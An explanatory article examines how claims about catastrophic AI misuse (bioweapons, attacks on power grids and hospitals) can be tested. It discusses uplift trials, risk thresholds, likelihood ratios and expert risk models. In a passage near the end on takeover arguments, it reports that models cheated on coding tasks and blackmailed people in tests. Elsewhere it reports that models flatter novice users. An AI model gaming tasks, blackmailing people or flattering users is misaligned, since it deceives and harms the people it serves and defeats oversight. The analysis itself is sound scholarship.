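# Falsifiability and evidence in claims about catastrophic AI misuse

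## The claims and their parts

Since 2023, company executives, officials and researchers have claimed that people could misuse advanced artificial intelligence to kill on a large scale, above all with a pathogen, or to disable systems such as power grids and hospitals. They made these claims before any such event had happened, so the debate relies on indirect evidence from tests of AI models, trials with volunteers, simulated attacks, early cases of misuse and expert estimates. This also raises the question of whether the claims are falsifiable, meaning whether any observation could show them to be false.

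In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that across millions of people and a few years "there is a serious risk of a major attack" with biological weapons, with casualties potentially in the millions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 11 December, is more guarded. In this document, which describes a model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI reported no definitive evidence that its models could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but judged that they "remain on the cusp" of being able to do so. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns "across multiple critical infrastructure sectors" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

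### Capability, uplift, attack and policy

OpenAI's statement is about what a model can do for a user, the FBI's is about what attackers have been doing, and Amodei's is about what is likely to happen. Different evidence is relevant to each, so it helps to separate four kinds of claim.

A capability claim is a claim that a model can do a stated task, such as finding the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure. An uplift claim is a claim that a person gets further with the model than with the other tools available. Uplift is the difference in results between people who have the model and similar people who do not, so testing the model alone cannot measure it. An attack claim is a claim that an attack of a stated size will happen, or has a stated chance of happening, within a stated time. A policy claim is a claim that the danger justifies a particular law, safeguard or restriction.

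A related term is marginal risk, which *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses for the risk a model adds to what already exists through search engines, books and other software. A model may give uplift to volunteers in a laboratory exercise and still add almost no marginal risk, because nobody who wants to attack uses it or because attackers fail at some other stage. To assess marginal risk, an analyst needs a threat model, which describes who would attack, with what resources, by which steps and to what effect. The paper's biological threat model is a chain that runs from a malicious intention to an idea, to biological data such as a genome, to a live agent, to growing and testing it, and to its release.

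If p₁ is the chance that an attacker completes the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second after the first, and so on, the chance of completing the attack is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. A model that doubles one of these chances doubles the chance of completing the attack, but if another step's chance is close to zero for that attacker, the overall chance is still close to zero.

Most of the abilities in dispute are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. OpenAI said of its own products, in a statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, that the skills that drive scientific progress, such as reasoning over biological data, could also help people make weapons. One reason capability claims often meet little resistance is that a company selling a model to biologists does not want to deny that the model is good at biology.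 The harder argument begins with claims about uplift.

### A biological example

Amodei makes all four claims in one essay. The capability claim is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "are approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed to create and release a biological weapon from start to finish. The uplift claim is that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The attack claim is that there is a serious risk of a major attack. The policy claims are that AI companies should block weapons-related output, that governments should begin with transparency rules, and that the time for legislation aimed at bioweapons "may be approaching soon".

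Capability has the most evidence behind it. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI judged that its best models were not capable enough to pose severe biological risks, even without safeguards. By July, it was treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives that model the same rating, again as a precaution. It reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48 per cent on 156 questions about failed experiments, which scientists wrote from their own unpublished procedures. The 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs was 36 per cent. The newest outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), describes the later model as highly capable but finds no distinct step change.

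Questions of this kind are meant to reach tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the example of moving exactly 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* argues that lack of such skill holds attackers back more than any shortage of materials, because living agents change and react to handling, and people learn to cope with that only through long trial and error. But Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, suggested to Transformer that people may call the knowledge tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered pieces without years of experience, in which case a model could hold a good deal of it.

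Even if Götting is right about the model, the user still has to do the laboratory work. In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on a SecureBio troubleshooting test. But Transformer reported that a mid-2025 model made no significant difference when the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks. Some novices had the model and others had the internet without AI, and only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks. Models have improved since, so the trial does not settle what a beginner could do with Astra, but together the two results show that expert-level test scores can coexist with little measurable uplift. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that further laboratory studies of uplift may change its rating of the model.

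Suppose Amodei's figure is right and a model doubles the likelihood of success. That could mean a rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10 to 20 per cent. The expected number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try, which laboratory studies cannot measure. Amodei acknowledges the difficulty, and calls the gap between a model's usefulness and the inclination of bad actors to use it "the best objection". A biological weapon may infect the person who makes it, it is hard to aim, and the work takes months of patience that most disturbed individuals lack. He replies that motives change, that ideological terrorists do put in long effort, and that a rare motive "only has to materialize once". This is a good reason not to put the chance at zero, but it does not provide an estimate. "Serious risk" within "a few years" also gives no number or date to check, which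 is part of why such claims are hard to refute. In Fortune's (2025) summary, OpenAI's framework makes a similar step, from a model that can help novices to biological or chemical terror attacks that could become "more likely and frequent".

A correct claim about an attack would not show which policy to adopt. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He wants mandatory screening of such orders alongside safeguards on models. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of useful measures against biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Two people can agree on the danger and still disagree about whether to regulate chatbots or DNA suppliers first, and they would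 need evidence about the measures to settle it.

### An infrastructure example

The capability claim is firmer for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, defines a model as "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. At the time, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this definition. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra did meet it, "with the right tools and access".

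That fact about Astra doesn't establish that criminals gain from it. OpenAI released the model with stronger protections against misuse, and attackers may be working with other models. The claim that criminals are gaining comes from Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, whom ThreatBeat quoted as telling a conference that many criminal groups now have "nation-state-type capabilities that they would not otherwise have". The phrase "would not otherwise have" makes this a claim about uplift. Leatherman's judgement from casework deserves weight, but he gave no measured comparison between groups with AI and groups without it.

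The attack claim, from an Axios newsletter, is that coming AI-driven attacks "could halt production at factories, knock hospitals offline or control power grids". It is incomplete because it gives no size, probability or date. The FBI's warning of 5 December is much more definite about time, dating the campaigns to October 2026 at the latest. But Skinner's account of the warning describes breached systems and stolen data, and the FBI named neither the agencies hit nor the culprits. The FBI had also warned about ARTEX, an automated hacking tool that attackers have used since at least August against energy and healthcare organisations, among others. An intruder who copies an electricity company's files has attacked a critical infrastructure sector without cutting off any power. The FBI's phrase "largely automated cyberattacks", reported in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated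 cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026), also describes a method and does not specify the scale of damage.

The policy claims in this case can be justified by less than the Axios scenario. According to Constantin, the FBI wants organisations to contain intrusions automatically and to have a human approve payments. Ordinary theft is reason enough for both. OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August because of a capability it could not rule out. A law restricting who may use such models would need a stronger case, which Amodei's own ranking complicates. He ranks cyber below biology because he thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

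### Who the attacker is

A claim about AI misuse can be true of one kind of actor and false of another. A novice has no training in the relevant field, a trained individual has a degree or job in it, and a state has laboratories, staff, money and time.

OpenAI sets separate biological thresholds for the danger from novices and the danger of novel weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can help novices create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human. Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of OpenAI's four current tests for it, so the company treats the danger from novices as present and the danger of novel weapons as not yet present.

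Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were still more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. Tests described there suggested that models speed up experts' research but tend to confuse beginners, through flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. The two positions are compatible, because a model well below OpenAI's Critical level could still give a resentful virologist quicker help with a known pathogen. The case Anthropic made public in September 2026 also involved trained people. The company said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

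Amodei's argument, though, depends on people without training. He suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill lacks the skill. A model that gave the loner a virologist's ability would break that correlation. Transformer notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and biological attacks remain extremely rare, which fits Amodei's view that skilled people seldom want to do this. If models mainly help people who are already skilled, however, the number of capable attackers grows far less than he fears.

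State weapons programmes also ran into difficulties, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, so expertise and money do not remove every obstacle. But a state can hire a virologist, so advice that would greatly improve a beginner's chances probably adds little to a state's. Leatherman's claim about hackers is similarly limited, because criminals could be catching up with states without states having become more dangerous.

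### What counts as a catastrophe

Amodei has millions of deaths in mind, but legal and corporate definitions of catastrophe start much lower. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set its threshold in its 2025 risk management framework at more than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure.

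The choice of threshold changes which evidence is relevant. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50 more by Transformer's count. By casualties alone, that attack would meet California's threshold but not xAI's threshold for deaths. Proof that AI makes another such attack more likely would therefore support a claim about catastrophe as California defines it, but would be very little evidence for a claim about a pandemic. The monetary thresholds matter more for attacks on infrastructure. An attack that destroyed over a billion dollars' worth of grid equipment would qualify under both definitions even if it killed no one.

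Many companies give no figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI developers against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

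### How the claims reached policy in 2023

In spring 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could shorten the time users spend finding and compiling obscure public information, and that this would help people without scientific training most. A few weeks later *Science* ran a news story about a classroom exercise at MIT, which Soice and colleagues wrote up as *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four students with no scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour they had four candidate pathogens and general advice on how to obtain one. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory experience. As Peppin and colleagues point out, the exercise had no comparison group working from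 the internet alone. It also didn't test whether untrained people could obtain the pathogens, only what chatbots would tell them.

A run of press reports followed, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits them with helping to bring the subject to top policymakers. Before Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. The summit's declaration referred to potential catastrophic harm from AI and biotechnology. At about the same time, President Biden issued an executive order that named biological threats as a focus for testing AI models, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump later rescinded the order. The missing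 comparison came only in 2024, when the research organisation RAND had 45 people plan attacks with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans.

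## Why the claims are hard to refute before an attack

Amodei's claim of a "serious risk of a major attack" within a few years is hard to refute partly because of its form. Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, held that a scientific theory makes predictions that future observations might show to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as a claim nobody can show to be false, because failing to find one in a particular place leaves every other place to search. It contrasts this with "all swans are white," which nobody can fully verify but a single black swan refutes.

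The claim that an attack will happen some day is like the claim that unicorns exist. One attack would confirm it, but a year without an attack cannot refute it, because one might come the year after. The claim that no model can help a novice make a biological weapon is like the claim that all swans are white. A single novice who succeeded because of a model would refute it, but no number of failures would prove it. These limits apply whether the danger is large or small.

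Popper thought that unfalsifiable claims could be meaningful and could become testable later, as Copernicus's theory of a sun-centred universe did once astronomers had worked out what to look for.

### Adding a date, a size and an attacker

Someone could make the attack claim testable by saying that, before the end of 2028, a person without a biology degree will use an AI model to make and release a pathogen that kills more than 50 people. If 2028 ends without such an attack, the claim is false. The death threshold prevents a minor poisoning from counting as confirmation. The description of the attacker matters too, because an attack by a state laboratory would be little evidence of how much chatbots help novices. A testable claim about infrastructure might be that criminals using AI will cut off power to 100,000 homes for at least a day before the end of 2027.

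A prediction that specifies a date and death toll can be false even if the danger is real, because the attack might come later or kill fewer people. Refuting one such prediction rules out only one version of the threat, although someone whose dated predictions fail repeatedly has less and less reason for confidence.

Capability and uplift claims are much easier to refute, because a test can produce evidence against them within months. OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra's troubleshooting score would be in doubt if outsiders put the same questions to the same model and it scored only half as high.

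### Testing a probability

Many people who worry about attacks give a probability, such as a 1 per cent chance of an attack each year, rather than predicting one by a certain date. Neither a year without an attack nor a year with one contradicts that figure, so evidence can only make it more or less credible compared with some other figure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets out the usual way to make the comparison. Evidence E supports hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if E is more probable when H₁ is true than when H₂ is true. The strength of the support is the likelihood ratio:

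P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂)

A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither hypothesis. A ratio of 20 means the evidence was 20 times as probable under H₁, so a person who first thought the two equally plausible should now favour H₁ at odds of 20 to 1.

If the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is p in every year, and the years are independent, the probability of n years without an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, used this reasoning for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect that doctors fear. The highest rate still compatible with zero events, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For three years this gives about 0.63, so three years without an attack rule out only annual risks above about 63 per cent. At that risk, three years would still pass without an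 attack about one time in 20.

Distinguishing between two small risks takes much longer. Expert estimates of the annual risk include 1 per cent and 0.15 per cent. A year without an attack is about 1.0086 times as probable under the lower estimate (0.9985 ÷ 0.99). It would take about 350 such years to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, since 1.0086³⁵⁰ ≈ 20.

| Years without an attack | Highest annual risk not ruled out (95% confidence) | Likelihood ratio for 0.15% over 1% |
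|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.03 |
| 10 | 26% | 1.09 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.29 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.35 |
| 350 | 0.9% | 20 |

An attack would be far more informative than a quiet year. It would favour the 1 per cent figure by 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 to 1, and some 220 quiet years would be needed to cancel that out. The 20 to 1 ratio is also a convention. According to *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), the philosopher Ian Hacking, whose name is attached to the law of likelihood, later noted that the same ratio need not mean equally strong evidence in every application.

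The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but it will change as models, safeguards and attackers do, so nobody will ever have 350 comparable years to count. A count of zero is also unreliable unless the search was thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for it. A pandemic would be hard to miss, but a failed attempt in a garage might never be discovered, and police might not learn that a successful attacker had used a chatbot.

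Experiments can produce evidence much faster. Suppose one person thinks that half of all novices with a model could complete a certain laboratory task, and another thinks only a tenth could. If the first two novices who try it both succeed, the result favours the higher estimate by (0.5 ÷ 0.1)², or 25 to 1. It is difficult to infer from success at a laboratory task whether novices could carry out an attack.

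### Obstacles to a direct test

The most informative experiment would ask volunteers to carry out a biological attack, some with a model and some without. That would be a serious crime, and a disaster if it worked. The law can also obstruct much milder tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how AI companies report tests of their models' chemical and biological abilities. They accept that a company may be unable to compare its model with human experts if the comparison would involve making prohibited substances. In one of their example passages, a company explains that export controls covered even the knowledge in its test, so recruiting people to take it would have required approvals that take six to twelve months. Cyber researchers have more freedom because they can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone, but they can't lawfully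 cut a city's power to find out whether its hospitals would cope.

Researchers therefore study substitutes for a real attack, and the choice of substitute can change the answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a study in which novices worked on biological problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In Active Site's laboratory trial, by contrast, models made no significant difference to completion rates. The report of that trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), describes several differences from a real project. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than it would be for an attacker. But they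 also banned study outside the four-hour sessions and contact with anyone who might help, restrictions an attacker would not face. Because some of these differences helped participants and others hindered them, the trial's result does not set a clear upper or lower limit on what a real attacker could do.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. The laboratory trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and the trial's results came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Companies' own assessments become outdated just as quickly. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI had reversed its earlier view by April 2025 and judged that its models were approaching its high-risk level. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had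 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53 in its trials on acquiring biological weapons. If models keep improving, a null result goes out of date, because the next model may help where the last one did not. A positive result stays valid longer, because a newer model can usually do what an older one did unless its safeguards prevent it.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check either kind of result. A full account of a dangerous test might help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues advise companies to leave the sensitive parts out of their reports, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. This is a reasonable compromise, but the public still has to trust the people who saw the evidence. Secrecy can protect a weak case for either alarm or reassurance. Companies also leave out information for reasons other than danger,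 and McCaslin and colleagues complain that company reports often omit basic facts about methods.

### When prevention works

Successful prevention is also hard to distinguish from the absence of danger. Suppose a believer thinks that the annual chance of an attack would be 1 per cent without safeguards, and that safeguards stop 85 per cent of attacks, leaving a chance of 0.15 per cent. A sceptic thinks that the chance was 0.15 per cent all along and that the safeguards do nothing. Both expect the same number of quiet years, so the likelihood ratio between their views is 1, even after a thousand years without an attack. The quiet therefore cannot prove either that safeguards work or that they were never needed. The emergency repairs to the programming language PHP in October 2026 left room for the same argument, because no wave of mass attacks was reported immediately afterwards.

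To separate the two views, researchers have to compare cases where the protection differs. If safeguards are holding attackers back, people should get further with unprotected models than with protected ones. Active Site gave its volunteers models without the usual safety filters, so the filters can't explain the null result. Records of blocked requests also help, but only to a limited extent. When Anthropic blocked scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons, it provided evidence that people were seeking that kind of help, but not that they would have produced a weapon if the company had let them continue.

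### Replies that protect a claim

Even a good experiment rarely refutes a claim by itself, because a prediction depends on many assumptions besides the theory. If the prediction fails, the theory or any of those assumptions could be wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. For example, anyone who predicts that novices with an AI model will do better in a laboratory also assumes that the novices know how to question the model, that the tasks resemble the real work, and that the trial has enough volunteers to detect a difference.

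This lets believers answer any null result by saying that the next model will be better. Popper thought such a reply could be legitimate, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Popper contrasted this with Marxism. In his account, Marxists had predicted that capitalism would collapse first in the most advanced economies, and when it did not, they blamed counter-revolutionaries without making any new prediction that could fail.

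By this standard, "the next model will be better" is legitimate if the believer says what the model will do, for whom and by when. Hong and colleagues reported that volunteers struggled with one task partly because the models often got DNA sequences wrong. A believer could predict that a model which gets the sequences right will double the share of novices who complete that task. If the model improves and the novices don't, the explanation has failed. The believer might instead say that the volunteers used the models badly. Zhang's study gives this some support, since models working alone often beat novices who had their help. But in the laboratory trial, the people who used the models most were not significantly more successful at growing cells. A believer who still favours this explanation should predict that better training, rather than more use, will make the difference. Without a date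 and a task, "the next model will be better" is an evasion, because the believer can repeat it after every failure.

Sceptics can likewise respond to bad news by saying that AI was not necessary. If police found that a poisoner had spent weeks consulting a chatbot, a sceptic could say that the same information was in a textbook. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that criticises the case for restricting open models, offers two principles that make this reply testable. The principle of substitution requires evidence that the model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere. The blocker principle requires evidence that lack of this information is what stops people from making biological weapons.

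A sceptic who applies these principles is committed to predictions. If the chatbot added nothing, similar people with search engines, textbooks and the same amount of time should do about as well. If information was never the obstacle, better answers should not raise the rate of success. Whether information is "easily" found depends on who is looking, because a fact that takes an expert a minute to find might take a novice a month. For cyberattacks, someone who doubts Leatherman's claim that AI has given criminal groups new abilities could predict that groups without AI have improved just as much. But a sceptic who says "they could have found it anyway" about every case, without saying what would count as real help, makes the position impossible to refute, as Popper accused the Marxists of doing.

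Companies can protect their conclusions in the same way, by deciding after a test what the result means. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask each company to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance. Their example report lists five warning signs, such as a rise of at least 30 percentage points in novices' performance, any three of which would put the model in a higher risk category. The fictional company in the report sends this list to the British and American government AI institutes before running the tests. People could dispute the exact numbers, but a company that had done this could not quietly change the threshold after seeing the scores.

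### The charge that AI risk is unfalsifiable

Critics have called claims about AI unfalsifiable mainly when the claim is that AI systems will themselves take over and kill everyone, rather than that people will misuse them. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument of the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) contrasts observable risks, such as job losses, with stories of extinction, which it regards as closer to ideology than to science. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects to putting a number on the chance of doom. In 1662 the merchant John Graunt used parish records to calculate that about 36 in every 100 children born in London died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his sums,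 but no such records exist for the end of humanity.

The most detailed version comes from *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, an AI company. It criticises a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop alien goals and kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier, weaker systems, rather than for a murderous superintelligence as proof. They call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable", and they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining each new finding after the fact.

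Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing models that cheated on coding tasks or blackmailed people in tests, and say that their theory predicts this kind of behaviour. They add that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating and blackmail are human behaviour, which fits the opposite theory better. They also argue that if models had alien goals, people would catch them plotting more often. This last argument is hard to reconcile with their main charge, because if the absence of plots counts against the theory, then the theory does predict something. Their complaint is more convincing if read as saying that Yudkowsky and Soares explain away each prediction that fails.

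Other defenders of the takeover argument reply that the problem affects both sides. An optimist who expects equally powerful AI but a harmless outcome makes the same predictions as the pessimist until the end, so progress in AI can't support one over the other. They also point out that a claim may be hard to check and still be true. Both points are correct, but neither is a reason to be confident of disaster.

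Andreessen's complaint that the claims are untestable applies much less to misuse claims, because they depend on what people can do with models that already exist. If a model gives novices substantial uplift, volunteers who use it should do better than volunteers who don't, and a large enough trial could fail to find that difference. Critics of the biological claims have often objected to the quality of the evidence instead. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* argues that policy papers were overconfident and cited studies that did not support them. It calls for better experiments, which implies that the claim can be tested.

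Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who thinks the need for laboratory skill will prevent one can both expect models to outscore virologists on written tests. Such scores support the claim about capability, but they do little to show which of them is right. A believer who cites each new record as further proof of a coming attack is relying on evidence that the sceptic also predicted.

The charge applies most clearly to attack claims with no date or size, and to uplift claims whose believers answer every null result by pointing to a later model. *Position* (2026), a paper about research on misaligned AI, accepts that people may sometimes have to act on uncertain evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic, but objects to describing that evidence as settled. By the same standard, which is fair here too, Amodei can argue for precautions against a risk he can't yet measure, as long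 as he doesn't treat the absence of a refutation as evidence that the risk is real.

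## Risk models and expert estimates

There is no record of past AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate a frequency, so researchers usually estimate the chance that an attacker completes each step and multiply these chances together. The result is very sensitive to the estimates. If an attack has seven steps and the attacker has a 30 per cent chance at each, the chance of completing all seven is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent, which is 36 times as high. Two experts who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree greatly about the whole attack. For the same reason, an AI model that raised every step from 30 to 50 per cent would raise the chance of a successful attack far more than one that made a single step certain, which would multiply it by 3.3.

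### The independence assumption

Success rates for people who have already completed the earlier steps are hard to find, so modellers often use the success rate of attackers in general. This treats the steps as independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the probability of success at the next.

In practice, people who manage a difficult laboratory procedure tend to be skilled and persistent, which also helps them with the other steps. Suppose one attacker in ten is capable and has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the seven steps, while the other nine each have about a 23 per cent chance. The average chance at each step is still 30 per cent. But about 4.8 per cent of all attackers would complete all seven steps, more than 200 times the 0.02 per cent that comes from multiplying the averages. Nearly all of the successes would come from the capable attackers.

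A simple chain can also underestimate the risk because it allows only one attempt at each step. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance per attempt has a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. But if the people who most want to cause a pandemic are the least able to, as Amodei suggests, then multiplying average motive by average ability overestimates the risk.

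### A model of the lone attacker

The most detailed public estimate comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He counted groups of up to five people as lone attackers if no state or terrorist organisation directs them. His model multiplies six quantities, four of which differ between people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else.

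| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory, today | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| The same, with AI help | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, today | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
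| The same, with AI help | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

The other two inputs are a 20 per cent chance that a released virus starts an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths if it does. For the PhDs, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 people who could carry out an attack today. Multiplying by 0.3 per million and then by the 20 per cent chance of an epidemic gives an annual chance of about 0.12 per cent. Adding the other two groups brings the total to 0.15 per cent, the figure Righetti reports. He estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year.

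The AI scenario assumes that, in a controlled trial, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and that expert judges in another study rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the PhDs' success in the laboratory, and that people without PhDs become twice as likely to try once they know their chances are better. Under these assumptions, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual chance of an epidemic rises to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, using the US disaster agency's figure of roughly $8.75 million per life. If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, he estimates a 1.3 per cent annual chance of an epidemic and 52,000 expected deaths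 a year. None of these figures allows for new safeguards.

The inputs vary greatly in quality. Education statistics give a reasonable count of PhDs, and natural pandemics show how many people an epidemic can kill. The chance that someone would try to cause one is much harder to estimate. Righetti judged that about two past plotters with science degrees might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which implies about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. When he used the rate of known plots against American presidents instead, he got 0.1 per million. His figure of 0.03 lies between the two. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

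Experts also disagree about laboratory skill. One group of 12 estimated a success rate of 55 to 75 per cent for highly skilled people, while answers to a later survey implied about 11 per cent for biology PhDs. The report's text gives graduates a 50 per cent success rate outside the laboratory, but its tables give 26 or 33 per cent.

Righetti's stated uncertainty is wide. His 90 per cent range for the annual risk is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent today and 0.15 to 13 per cent with AI help. The ranges overlap, but the increase is better supported than either figure because the same doubts about motive affect both. His range for today's expected deaths is 146 to 35,000 a year, and the headline figure of 2,000 is the median of his simulations. The mean, which is the figure needed for a cost-benefit analysis, is probably several times larger because the high results lie much further from the median than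 the low ones.

The model is most useful for showing which changes matter. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. A laboratory trial can measure the change in ability, but the change in willingness depends on whether potential attackers hear that AI makes success more likely and believe it.

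Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model in spring 2025 and gave their own estimates. The medians were 0.1 per cent a year today and 0.6 per cent in the AI scenario. These are close to Righetti's results, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his reasoning and numbers before they answered, and he acknowledges that it may have anchored them. They still differed so much that some of their 90 per cent ranges for the same input did not overlap.

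### Strong attackers and weak ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a more abstract chain of steps to ask who would be most likely to cause a biological event. They assumed that a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak, that power raises the chance of success at every step, and that the steps are independent. In their model, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, but weak actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls.

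Suppose an attack takes seven steps. Strong actors have a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and weak actors 30 per cent, but there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one. A strong actor is 3⁷, or 2,187, times as likely as a weak one to complete all seven steps, which outweighs the difference in numbers. If AI removed just one step, that ratio would fall to 729, and the next successful attack would be more likely to come from a weak actor.

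Righetti's inputs follow the same pattern. Biology PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people he counts, but they account for about three-quarters of today's risk. In the AI scenario, their share drops to about a fifth, and science graduates account for most of the rest.

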